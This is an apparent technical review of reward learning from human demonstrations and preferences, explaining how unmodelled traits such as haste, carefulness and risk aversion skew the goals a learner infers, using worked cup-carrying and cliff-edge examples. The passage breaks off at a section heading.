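# Carefulness, haste and other hidden human traits in learning goals from demonstrations and feedback

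## Learning a goal from what people do

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from how they behave. Engineers use it because most goals are hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows quite how to state either goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot given a rough statement often satisfies it without doing what anyone wanted. The system can instead infer the goal by watching a person scramble eggs, or by showing a person two attempts and asking which is better.

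Inferring a goal from what someone does requires assumptions about how they behave. Their actions depend on what they want, but also on how careful they are, how rushed they are, how much risk they tolerate and how much effort they will spend. The learner never observes these traits directly. If its assumptions about them are wrong, it can infer the wrong goal, and more data of the same kind may not correct the error.

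### Demonstrations, judgements and rewards

A demonstration is a record of a person, the demonstrator, doing the task. It consists of a sequence of situations and the actions the person took in them, which researchers call a trajectory. For a driver parking a car, the trajectory is the car's positions together with the movements of the wheel and the brake.

Judging behaviour takes less effort than demonstrating it. An annotator looks at two outputs and says which is better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Judgements work even when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it, for instance when a robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Companies that train language models collect the same kind of comparisons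 between written answers.

The goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

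In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning the reward function rather than copying behaviour, because the reward function is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task. A system that copies a sequence of arm movements will fail in a kitchen with the stove on the other side, but one that knows the goal can plan a new sequence.

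Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem central to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir preferred to keep the uncertainty. In their example, a person repeatedly takes an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any of the three would explain the choice, and the data don't justify picking one.

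### Inference, and the rule that links goals to choices

Keeping the uncertainty means treating the problem as Bayesian inference:

$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \text{reward})\; p(\text{reward})$$

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before anyone observed anything. For example, the prior might favor reward functions that give no reward in most situations and a lot in a few. The factor before it, the likelihood, is the probability that a person with a given reward function would have behaved in the observed way. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the learner's updated distribution over goals.

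Assumptions about people enter through the likelihood, which requires a behaviour model, a rule that gives the probability of each action or judgement for a given reward function. The model has to allow for mistakes. Under the simplest rule, that people always choose the best option, a single mistake would have probability zero given the true reward function and would permanently rule that function out.

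Nearly everyone uses the Boltzmann model instead, in which better options are more likely but worse ones remain possible. For a choice $c$ from a set $C$ of options,

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The parameter beta measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At beta = 0, the person chooses at random. As beta grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the best options, and each observed choice becomes a hard constraint that no other available option was better. This choice rule, the Boltzmann distribution, has a long history in psychology and economics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also derive it from the assumption that a person settles for good enough. If we know only that someone's choices fall short of the best by some average amount, the Boltzmann distribution adds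 the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower beta.

When actions have later consequences, the exponent has to account for them, so Ramachandran and Amir replace the immediate reward with the Q-value, the total reward a person can expect after taking the action and then acting as well as possible. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout, which lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions to get the likelihood of a whole demonstration. A demonstrator who starts to hurry halfway through breaks that assumption. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts what it calls the standard Boltzmann rationality model.

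Jeon and colleagues point out that demonstrations and judgements are the same kind of evidence under this rule, because both are choices from a set. A person making a judgement chooses between the two outputs on the screen, while a person giving a demonstration chooses from every trajectory they could have produced. Nobody writes down the set of possible trajectories, so the learner has to guess it.

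With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B))}$$

or, put differently, the log-odds of choosing A are beta times the difference in reward. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B; 0 means an even chance.) This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings rest on the same idea: a gap in rating points translates into a probability of winning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the canonical way to build a reward model for a language model. Engineers take a language model, have it output one score instead of text, and adjust it until the score differences make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Beta usually disappears from the formula at this point, fixed at 1 for everybody.

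Christiano and colleagues found that the plain formula did not quite fit people. It implies that errors vanish once one clip is much better than the other, but real annotators still make occasional mistakes. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95% however obvious the question. This change is sensible, but it assumes that every annotator is equally careful. The formula also adds up reward over a clip without regard to when it arrives, which assumes that the annotator does not mind waiting. A footnote in the same paper says that inferring the person's actual attitude to delay would also be reasonable.

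### Adding the trait

Write z for whatever traits matter: carefulness, hurry, tolerance of risk. Beta can itself be one of them. The likelihood then becomes

$$p(\text{data} \mid \text{reward}, z)$$

and the learner has to do something about z, since the data do not include it. It has three options.

The learner can fix z, choosing one value and treating every person as that type. This is the usual practice, and papers often adopt it without comment. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that the probability of the evidence should also depend on their version of beta, which they treat as a plain parameter because that is simpler. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that earlier work typically set the rationality level to a constant, whatever the type or quality of the feedback. In its simulations and a user study, setting the level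 too high could severely damage the learned reward, and fitting it to real data helped.

The learner can also infer z along with the reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this for a group of people who share one goal. They give each demonstrator a beta and a bias, which is a distortion in how that person perceives the shared reward. Their algorithm estimates the betas, biases and shared reward together, and demonstrators with a high beta count for more in the reward estimate. The method requires a record of which demonstrations came from the same person.

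Or the learner can marginalise over z. To marginalise is to average the model's predictions over the possible values of a latent variable (a quantity the learner never observes), weighted by their probability:

$$p(\text{data} \mid \text{reward}) = \sum_z p(\text{data} \mid \text{reward}, z)\; p(z \mid \text{reward})$$

If traits and goals are unrelated in the population, the last factor is $p(z)$. The learner then assumes no particular type of person, but it needs an estimate of how common each type is. The last two options overlap, because a learner that infers a joint distribution over reward and z, then sums out z to report on the reward alone, has marginalised.

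Steinhardt and Evans use a small example to show why the choice of behaviour model matters. An invented person, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. They ran inverse reinforcement learning on her choices with two behaviour models. The first assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and pleasures too much weight, again of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, the first model assigned almost all the probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she did finish it, the estimate of how much she cared only rose back to about its starting value, because the model could explain the delay followed by the work only as noise. The second model never assigned high probability to her not caring. The first model did include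 a hidden trait, the noise level, but that trait could not describe procrastination.

### Two ways to go wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts in it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. No choice of rewards can fix the model, because it cannot represent a shopper who would have preferred the cheaper pack but never saw it. The model may still predict purchases in that shop well. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* makes the general point that accurate predictions of what people do don't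 guarantee correct values for the hidden quantities behind their behavior.

A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value. The absolute level of reward in the Bradley-Terry model is not identifiable. Adding 10 to the reward of every output leaves the differences between rewards, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged, so no number of comparisons could detect the addition. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value. This ambiguity can exist even when the model is exactly right, but it is harmless here because adding a constant changes no ranking. Ambiguities between a person's goal and a person's traits are more serious, and one may already be visible in the formula, where beta appears only multiplied by the reward.

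### A cup carried across a room

One small example (our illustration) puts all of this into numbers. A person carries a full cup across a room. They can take a short route, or a detour that takes d seconds longer and lowers the chance of a spill by 4 percentage points. Suppose a spill costs L and a second costs 1. The detour then saves 0.04L in expected spills and costs d in time, so in the Boltzmann model the log-odds of taking it are

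$$\beta\,(0.04L - d)$$

Let L = 200 and d = 6. The detour gains 8 and loses 6, so it is the better route by 2. With beta = 1, the person takes it with probability 0.88. With beta = 0.1, the probability is 0.55, close to chance, even though the person minds a spill just as much.

Now suppose the learner observes one crossing, by the short route, and has only two candidate goals, L = 200 and L = 50, with equal prior probability. If it fixes beta at 1, the short route has probability 0.12 under the first goal and 0.98 under the second, so the posterior probability that L is 50 is 0.89. If it fixes beta at 0.1, the likelihoods are 0.45 and 0.60, and the posterior is 0.57. If it gives both values of beta equal probability and marginalises over them, the posterior from the same crossing is 0.74.

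Beta is only one of the traits that could shape a demonstration, and a model can represent haste in more than one way. The most literal is to give each second a larger penalty for someone in a hurry, say 2 instead of 1. If that person assigns a spill a penalty of 200, the detour saves 8 in expected spill penalties and adds 12 for time, a net loss of 4. For an unhurried person who assigns a spill a penalty of 50, the detour saves 2 and adds 6, again a net loss of 4. With beta = 1, both take the short route with probability 0.98. Yet a robot that will carry cups for them, with no need to rush, should take the detour for the first person and the short route for the second. A fast, spill-prone demonstration could therefore come from someone who cares little about spills or from someone in a hurry.

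## Ways to write carefulness and haste into a model of a person

People call someone careful for different reasons. A careful person may mind damage more than lost time, seldom slip when acting on a decision, worry about the worst case, take later consequences seriously, or put effort into getting a movement right. Each of these traits has its own formula, and the formulas predict different behavior. To illustrate all five with the cup example, we add some figures of our own, as we do for the other cup figures below. The short route takes 10 seconds and has a 5% chance of a spill, while the detour takes 16 seconds and has a 1% chance.

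The learner's designer also has to decide what it should do with an estimated trait. It can copy the trait and act as the person would, or correct for the trait and pursue the same goal without it. Behavioural data can't settle which is right, because that depends on whether the trait is part of what the person wants or gets in the way of it.

### A price on time

The simplest approach is the one from the previous section, a higher cost per second for someone in a hurry. With a cost of w per second and L per spill, a route that takes t seconds and spills with probability p has an expected cost of

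$$w\,t + p\,L$$

The detour is better when 0.04L exceeds 6w, meaning the person would give up more than 150 seconds to avoid a spill. Careful people are above that threshold and hurried people are below it.

Whether a robot should copy w depends on why the person put a high value on time during the recording. Someone who always values their time highly would presumably want the robot to do the same. Someone who was late for a train that day would not want the robot to keep rushing when it has the whole afternoon. The two recordings can look identical, and choosing between these explanations means deciding which of the person's circumstances should count.

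Correcting the pace of robot demonstrations is easy to justify, because the equipment often sets that pace. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that even people with over 100 hours of practice could not steer robot arms as fluently as they use their own hands, and attributes this to poor views of the scene, the missing sense of touch and delays in the equipment. A robot that imitates such recordings will also be slow.

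Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, speed up slow demonstrations with a model of how fast people move along a given path. They train the model on recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely and of people moving a gripper by hand. For each slow recording, they keep the path and replace the timing with the pace the model predicts for the faster of the two groups. On a real robot, the resulting system stacked cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for the default, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A system trained only on the fastest quarter of the recordings succeeded in 9 of 30.

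### Steadiness of choice

Beta, the consistency parameter of the Boltzmann model, describes a different kind of carelessness. A person with a low beta takes needless detours as well as reckless short cuts, whereas a high penalty on time can only push people towards the short route. For example, if the penalty is 50 for a spill and 1 for each second, the short route is better, yet a person with beta = 0.1 still takes the detour 40% of the time.

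This makes beta the most obvious trait for a learner to correct for, since hardly anyone wants a robot to reproduce their slips. But in practice, estimates of beta also reflect whatever the model leaves out. A model that includes only spills and time will rate a person as inconsistent for taking a longer route to say hello to a colleague. Treating any action as a mistake assumes something about the person's goals, and a robot that "corrects" this detour removes something the person wanted.

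Beta also doesn't represent how long someone thinks before acting. Models of response time represent that with a separate parameter, the amount of evidence a person waits for before answering.

### Aversion to bad outcomes

Two people can put the same price on a spill and still differ in how much weight they give to the chance of one. Engineers describe this with a risk measure, a function that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The average is one such measure, and a person who goes by the average is risk-neutral. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the bad tail. For an uncertain cost Z that varies continuously and a level alpha between 0 and 1,

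$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Z \mid Z \ge v_{1-\alpha}(Z)\,\right]$$

where $v_{1-\alpha}(Z)$ is the cost that Z exceeds only a fraction alpha of the time. At alpha = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at alpha = 0.1 it is the average over the worst tenth of cases.

If a spill has a penalty of 100 and each second a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 15 for the short route and 17 for the detour, so a risk-neutral person takes the short route. A person with alpha = 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of crossings on each route. Half of those end in a spill on the short route and a tenth on the detour, so the average penalties are 60 and 26, and this person takes the detour. A risk-neutral person who gives a spill a penalty of 1,000 gets the same two averages over all crossings.

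They behave differently when spills are common, and this form of risk aversion can then make someone look reckless. If a wet floor raises the chance of a spill to 40% on the short route and 12% on the detour, the worst tenth of crossings consists entirely of spills on both routes. The person with alpha = 0.1 therefore compares 110 with 116 and takes the short route. The risk-neutral person takes the detour, whether the penalty for a spill is 100 or 1,000.

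Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), built a learner that infers a person's risk measure from demonstrations. They allowed any coherent risk measure, not only CVaR. A coherent risk measure satisfies four conditions. If one cost is never higher than another, it can't be riskier. Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds that amount to the risk. Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number. The risk of two costs combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

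A theorem from mathematical finance makes this family manageable. Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the worst average cost over some set of probability distributions:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the risk envelope. The person is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true distribution, and plans for the worst case if it contains every distribution. For CVaR at 0.1, the set contains every distribution that raises no outcome's probability more than tenfold. The 5% chance of a spill can therefore become 50%, which gives the earlier figure of 60.

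The learner starts with every distribution in the risk envelope and rules some out after each observed action, assuming that the action was the best one given the person's attitude to risk. It also has to infer what the person dislikes, and it uses the timing of the task to do so. Participants drove a simulated car behind a leader that picked a random manoeuvre at fixed intervals. Just after each manoeuvre, the follower briefly faces no uncertainty, so their reaction depends only on what they dislike. The learner estimates these dislikes from the reactions, then estimates the risk envelope from how the person prepares for the next manoeuvre.

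Ten people used a joystick to follow a lead car in a driving game. The leader changed its behaviour every two seconds, with a 2.5% probability of slowing sharply. Some participants dropped back before every change and then closed up again, while others stayed close throughout. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another. The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral one for 8 of the 10 participants, with errors up to about 30% smaller. For one participant it did much worse, with an error of 11.6 against the risk-neutral model's 5.6. The inferred envelope for that person covered almost every possible distribution, and the researchers suggest that a minute of data may have been too little. The method also can't restore what it has removed from an envelope. A driver who starts out nervous and relaxes halfway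 through remains risk-averse in the model.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, repeated the experiment with ten participants in a commercial driving simulator with a wheel and pedals. This time the model used a Boltzmann rule to allow for imperfect choices. Every 1.5 seconds the leader did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22.0%. For relative speed, the largest improvement was 23.1%, and predictions were negligibly worse for one participant. The gains were largest for the drivers whom the model classed as most averse to risk or to unknown probabilities, as one would expect if the trait is real. However, ten people in one driving task is thin evidence.

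The choice of model also changed the inferred costs. For one driver who often braked pre-emptively, the risk-neutral model put a weight of 0.19 on being too close to the leader and 0.23 on falling behind. The risk-sensitive model's weights were 0.07 and 0.64, respectively. The driver's true weights are unknown, but a system that used the risk-neutral weights would give much less priority to keeping up.

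Whether a car that drives for these people should copy their caution depends on the reason for it. One participant kept about six car lengths back, and the inferred envelope put the leader's probability of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. If this driver hates the thought of a crash, there is a good case for copying the caution, since the driver would be in the car. If the driver believes that the leader brakes more than half the time, the car should use the true frequency. The theorem treats these two drivers as the same, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Some of the pessimism may also have been a sensible response to not knowing the probabilities, which the experimenters never told participants. A driver who tolerates a lot of risk is partly accepting it on behalf of other people on the road, who may not agree to have that attitude copied.

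A robot can also be cautious when its demonstrator was not. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that assigns the lowest available reward to any terrain whose value is still too uncertain after the demonstrations. In simulation, the robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios. It is cautious because it is uncertain about the reward, and it does not estimate the person's attitude to risk.

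### Impatience

Impatience enters through the discount factor, gamma, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$\text{value} = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t$$

An impatient person has a low gamma, which predicts different behaviour from a high penalty on time. Suppose a spill carries a penalty of 200 for the cleaning, which happens 20 minutes later. With gamma = 0.9 per minute, that penalty has only 12% of its full weight when the person chooses a route. The detour then reduces the expected cleaning penalty by about 1 but adds a time penalty of 6, so the impatient person takes the short route. If the same person had to clean up at once, the reduction would be 8 and they would take the detour. A person with a high penalty on time would choose the same route in both cases. Impatience makes people careless about delayed damage, but it gives a driver no reason to risk an immediate crash.

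With a constant discount factor gamma, a person's ranking of two future options stays the same as the options get closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, which Steinhardt and Evans illustrate with their story of Alice, the ranking can flip, so people put off things they had sincerely planned to do. The conflict between the person's earlier plan and what they did is a reason to correct for the discounting. But doing so means siding with their earlier self over their later one, which some will find paternalistic. A constant discounter never changes the plan, but the person who has to clean the carpet 20 minutes later may still wish that someone had taken the detour.

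A person who doesn't think far enough ahead can behave much like one who cares less about the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) treats foresight as varying with the situation.

### Care at a price

A person can also buy precision. They slow down, grip harder or look twice, and each of these takes effort. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, make this choice part of the model. Every action consists of a direction and a care level c. The intended move happens with probability

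$$1 - 2^{-c}$$

and the cost of moving rises in proportion to c. Each extra level therefore halves the chance of a slip and costs the same as the level before it.

The consequence is that care reveals stakes. Let each level cost k, and let a slip cost D on average (our illustration). The person minimises

$$k\,c + 2^{-c} D$$

Going from level c to c + 1 reduces the expected loss by D/2^(c+1), where D is the loss from a slip, so it is worthwhile as long as that reduction exceeds k. With k = 1, the best level is 5 when D is 50 and 7 when D is 200. Each doubling of D adds one level.

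Hanslope and Aitchison wanted this signal because ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has trouble distinguishing disastrous outcomes from mildly bad ones. If a person never steps off a cliff, the learner can infer that falling is bad, but not much about how bad. A Boltzmann demonstrator with beta = 1 steps off about once in 22,000 opportunities if the reward for falling is 10 lower than for the alternative, and effectively never if it is 1,000 lower (our illustration). Telling these two cases apart by counting falls would take an enormous number of demonstrations, but the care people take near the edge might show the difference after a few.

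Their test environment is a grid of four by six squares with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling ends the episode with a very large penalty, reaching the goal ends it with a moderate reward, and every move has a small cost. The researchers compared three learners:

- The baseline saw no care levels. It used an existing method in which demonstrators follow the Boltzmann model and moves always succeed. From 10,000 simulated rollouts (complete runs through the grid), it found both the cliff and the goal but massively underestimated the penalty for falling.
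- The second learner saw demonstrations with 14 levels of care. A computer calculated the optimal policy, which was more careful near the cliff and often moved away from it. From 100 rollouts of this policy, the learner recovered the severity of the fall.
- The third learner used 10 rollouts from a human player, who held down an arrow key for longer to be more careful. People don't play perfectly, so the researchers replaced the requirement of optimal behaviour with a penalty for reward functions under which the player's usual choices look bad. The inferred rewards varied considerably, but they still captured the severity of the fall.

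The comparison between 10,000 rollouts and 10 does not isolate the effect of care, because the baseline used a different algorithm in a world where moves never go wrong. The paper has no control that keeps the other learners' algorithm and slippery world and removes only the care levels. The second learner searches for rewards that separate the best action from the next best by as wide a margin as possible, up to a maximum reward of 1,000, so this cap partly determines how large the inferred penalty can get.

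The human evidence is weaker still. The only player was one of the authors, who knew the experiment's purpose and understood the grid well. The game displayed the care level and its cost on the screen, and the learner received the level as an explicit input, which it would not have outside a game. The study does support the idea that care carries information about stakes when the learner is given both the care level and its cost.

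The cost k represents the person's trait. A tired or hurried person has a higher k and takes less care. With k = 4 and D = 200, the best level of care is 5, which is also the best level for an unhurried person with k = 1 and D = 50. A learner that assumes the wrong k will misjudge D by the same factor.

Copying the person's level of care would rarely make sense. A robot with steadier hands than its owner can be just as safe with less effort, so it should take D from the person and work out its own level of care. It is harder to say whether it should also adopt the person's k. If k is high because care tires the person, the robot can ignore it. If k is high because someone has to wait while the cup is carried slowly across the room, the wait remains when the robot carries the cup, and the robot's builders have to decide how long to make that person wait.

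### Reading caution from movement

Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of a person's actions as a stand-in for care. Speed alone is a poor measure, since slow recordings may come from clumsy equipment. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) divides speed by the distance to the nearest obstacle, because there is less room to stop when an obstacle is close. A speed of half a metre per second scores 0.25 at a distance of two metres and 1 at half a metre (our arithmetic). The benchmark applies this ratio to robots, but it would work just as well for a person carrying a cup past a laptop.

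Consistency is another possible clue. Guo and colleagues observe that people move through empty space in many acceptable ways but do much the same thing each time when precision matters. They train a policy on the original recordings, sample many possible actions from it at each moment, and measure how widely these spread. They then speed the recording up only a little where the actions agree closely and more where the actions vary. The resulting robots worked about twice as fast on average. On one task, passing a cube between two arms, the success rate rose from 72% to 81%.

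This measure is sometimes wrong. *ESPADA* (2025) found that repetitive scooping looks precise by this measure because people repeat the same motion, even though it needs no fine control. In another task, the measure failed to identify a delicate grasp of a cup, so the grasp was sped up too much and the robot succeeded in only 1 of 20 attempts. Pauses are also ambiguous. Moon and colleagues assign recorded pauses zero duration, which is sensible if the operator was hesitating. But in one of *ESPADA*'s tasks, the robot must pause until an object on a conveyor reaches the right place.

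*Dance2Hesitate* (Bacula, 2026) provides recordings with a known amount of caution, which would help to test such clues. Dancers guided a robot arm towards a Jenga tower with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, and also made the same reach with their own arms. A learner meant to infer hesitancy from motion should at least rank these three levels correctly, though dancers performing hesitancy may move differently from people who are actually unsure.

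The most developed recent attempt uses the distance that people keep. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, start from the idea that people are more careful when they carry a glass of water near electronics than when they carry an empty cereal box. For a pair of objects $\phi$ at distance d, they define a score called viability, which is high when the situation is safe:

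$$v(d,\phi) = P(\hat d < d \mid \text{safe}, \phi)\; P(\text{safe} \mid \phi)$$

The first factor is the fraction of time in safe demonstrations that the two objects were closer together than d. For example, if the cup was within 30 centimetres of the laptop in 5% of the footage, the factor at 30 centimetres is 0.05 (our numbers). The second factor is a prior for how safe the pair is at any distance, taken from a language model that rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). Risk falls as viability rises.

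An exact calculation of the probability of safety would also divide by how often people bring the two objects that close together, safely or not. Estimating that frequency would require unsafe recordings, which the researchers did not have and did not want to make. They drop the term by assuming that, before anyone considers safety or the task, the distance between two objects does not depend on what the objects are, and they admit that they assume this partly for convenience. They also weaken the prior as distance grows, because otherwise a pair that the language model rated as unsafe would count as unsafe at any distance.

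For 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated how risky the movements looked. They gave the top rating 134 times out of 224 to paths planned with the risk field, and 62 times to paths steered by a person. Two policies that imitated human demonstrations received it 14 and 13 times. The totals for the top two ratings combined were nearly equal for the risk field and the human, at 196 and 191. In a separate test, 17 people ranked videos of possible movements in two scenes, and the risk field's safest and riskiest options matched theirs. The choices of ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 matched people's less reliably. However, that comparison covers only four judgements, and the language models received two frames from each video while the risk field received twenty.

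All the human footage for the first factor came from one participant, who made seven short videos after being asked to move objects around each other safely. The general definition of viability includes a scaling factor that can account for differences between people, but the version the researchers use has no variable for the person, so it attributes the whole distance to the objects. A more anxious participant would have carried the cup further from the laptop, and the same formula would have rated the laptop as more dangerous.

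## How assuming one fixed type of person shifts the inferred goal

If a learner treats everyone as the same type of person, its model has no variable for traits such as haste. When a demonstrator is in a hurry, the learner can only adjust the quantities that describe the goal. It adjusts them until its predictions match the person's behaviour as closely as possible, so the hurry shifts the inferred goal.

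### The closest wrong answer

Statisticians measure closeness here with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a person chooses option y with probability g(y), and the model with goal θ gives that option probability p(y | θ), the divergence is

$$D(g \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{p(y \mid \theta)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. It gets large when the model gives a low probability to something the person often does.

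A Bayesian learner moves towards the goal with the smallest divergence, even if none of the candidate goals is right. When it compares two goals, each observed choice multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of that choice's probabilities under the two goals. The logarithm of this ratio is, on average, the difference between the two divergences, so the odds in favour of the goal with the smaller divergence grow roughly exponentially with the number of observations.

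*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite list of candidates, the posterior concentrates on the one closest to the truth, whether or not the truth is on the list. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves this for much larger families of models, including some that no finite set of parameters can describe. The theorem assumes independent observations, a prior that gives enough probability to models near the closest one, and a family that is not too complex for the amount of data.

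Our cup example shows how assuming one fixed type of person shifts the inferred goal. A person assigns a penalty of 200 to a spill and, because they are in a hurry, a penalty of 2 to each second. The detour adds 2 seconds in half of the cases and 6 seconds in the other half. With beta = 1, the log-odds of taking the detour are 8 − 4 = 4 when it adds 2 seconds and 8 − 12 = −4 when it adds 6, so the person takes it in 98% of the short cases and 2% of the long ones.

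The learner has the right beta but assumes that everyone assigns a penalty of 1 to each second, so it estimates only the spill penalty. It would estimate 150 if it saw only short detours and 50 if it saw only long ones. From an even mixture it estimates 100, which predicts that the person takes the short detour 88% of the time and the long one 12% of the time.

Suppose the learner considers only two values, 100 and the true 200, and starts with equal odds. The average divergence is 0.07 for the wrong value and 1.01 for the true one, so each crossing typically multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong value by about 2.6. After ten crossings, those odds are about 12,000 to 1.

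Collecting more crossings makes this worse. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts a wrong prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate, with a wrong model, whose effect generally does not. The learner's error bars are also unreliable. With a correct model and plenty of data, a 95% interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. With a misspecified model, the interval shrinks around the wrong value that best fits the data, and it may contain even that value less than 95% of the time.

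One common fix gives each observation less weight by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.1, ten crossings count as one, and the learner needs a hundred crossings to reach odds of 12,000 to 1. It becomes confident more slowly but converges on the same answer. Jewson also reviews methods that replace the likelihood with a measure less sensitive to outliers. These can lead the learner to a different value, but if its model has no variable for hurry, it still has to explain the hurry in some other way.

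### The same edge for three people

A wrong assumption about carefulness can distort the goal even when the predictions are perfect. Take Hanslope and Aitchison's care formula from the previous section, in which care level c leaves a 2^(−c) chance of a slip and each unit of care costs k, and apply it to a single step beside an edge (our illustration). One slip in four goes over the edge, which costs L. All costs are in ordinary steps on level ground, so L = 100 means that the person would walk up to 100 extra steps to avoid a certain fall. The person minimises

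$$k\,c + \tfrac{1}{4}\,L\,2^{-c}$$

If care can vary continuously, setting the derivative to zero gives the best level:

$$c = \log_2\!\left(\frac{L \ln 2}{4k}\right)$$

The learner observes c and solves the same equation for L, which gives L = 4k·2^c / ln 2. To do that it needs a value for k, and it assumes k = 1 for everyone. Here are three people who all have L = 100:

| Cost of a unit of care (k) | Care chosen (c) | Chance of a fall per step | L inferred with k = 1 |
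|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.14% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.4% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 14% | 10 |

As before, the learner misjudges the stakes by the same factor as it misjudges k. People who find it easy to be careful make the edge look ten times worse than they think it is, and people who find it hard make the edge look a tenth as bad as they think it is.

If the learner instead fits one L to the average care of all three people, its estimate happens to be 100 because their errors cancel. If a second hasty person replaces the careful one, the estimate falls to about 22. Pooling people therefore works only if the assumed type is right for that particular group. Learners that pool annotators have the same problem.

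Each wrong estimate in the table predicts its person's care level exactly, so the divergence is zero. The model is technically not misspecified for these data, because one of its settings matches them. The cup example is easier to diagnose, because comparing the predicted 88% with the observed 98% shows that something is missing. Rawat and Rust (2026) give economists the same warning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To get a unique answer, researchers often assume they know the reward for one action in each situation. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits behaviour perfectly, and its predictions for new conditions may fail.

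Underestimating L tenfold does much more harm than overestimating it tenfold. Suppose a robot with k = 1 acts on each estimate. With the correct L = 100, its average loss from a step beside the edge is 5.6, counting both care and falls. If it uses an estimate of 1,000, it takes more care than it needs to and the average loss rises to 7.6. If it uses an estimate of 10, the average loss is 15.2, and over ten steps it has a 79% chance of going over the edge.

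The overestimate also makes the robot avoid the edge needlessly. It would walk up to 8 extra steps to avoid one step beside the drop, when anything over 5 is a waste. These detours are annoying, but the owner can see them and complain, whereas a robot that has learned from a hasty person looks efficient until it falls.

This asymmetry holds only when delay does little harm. If the robot is bringing an inhaler to someone who can't breathe, the long way round could be the dangerous choice. Assuming that everyone is hasty would inflate every estimate of L, so a designer can't rely on that assumption alone to make the learner safe.

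### Cold drinks and hurried mornings

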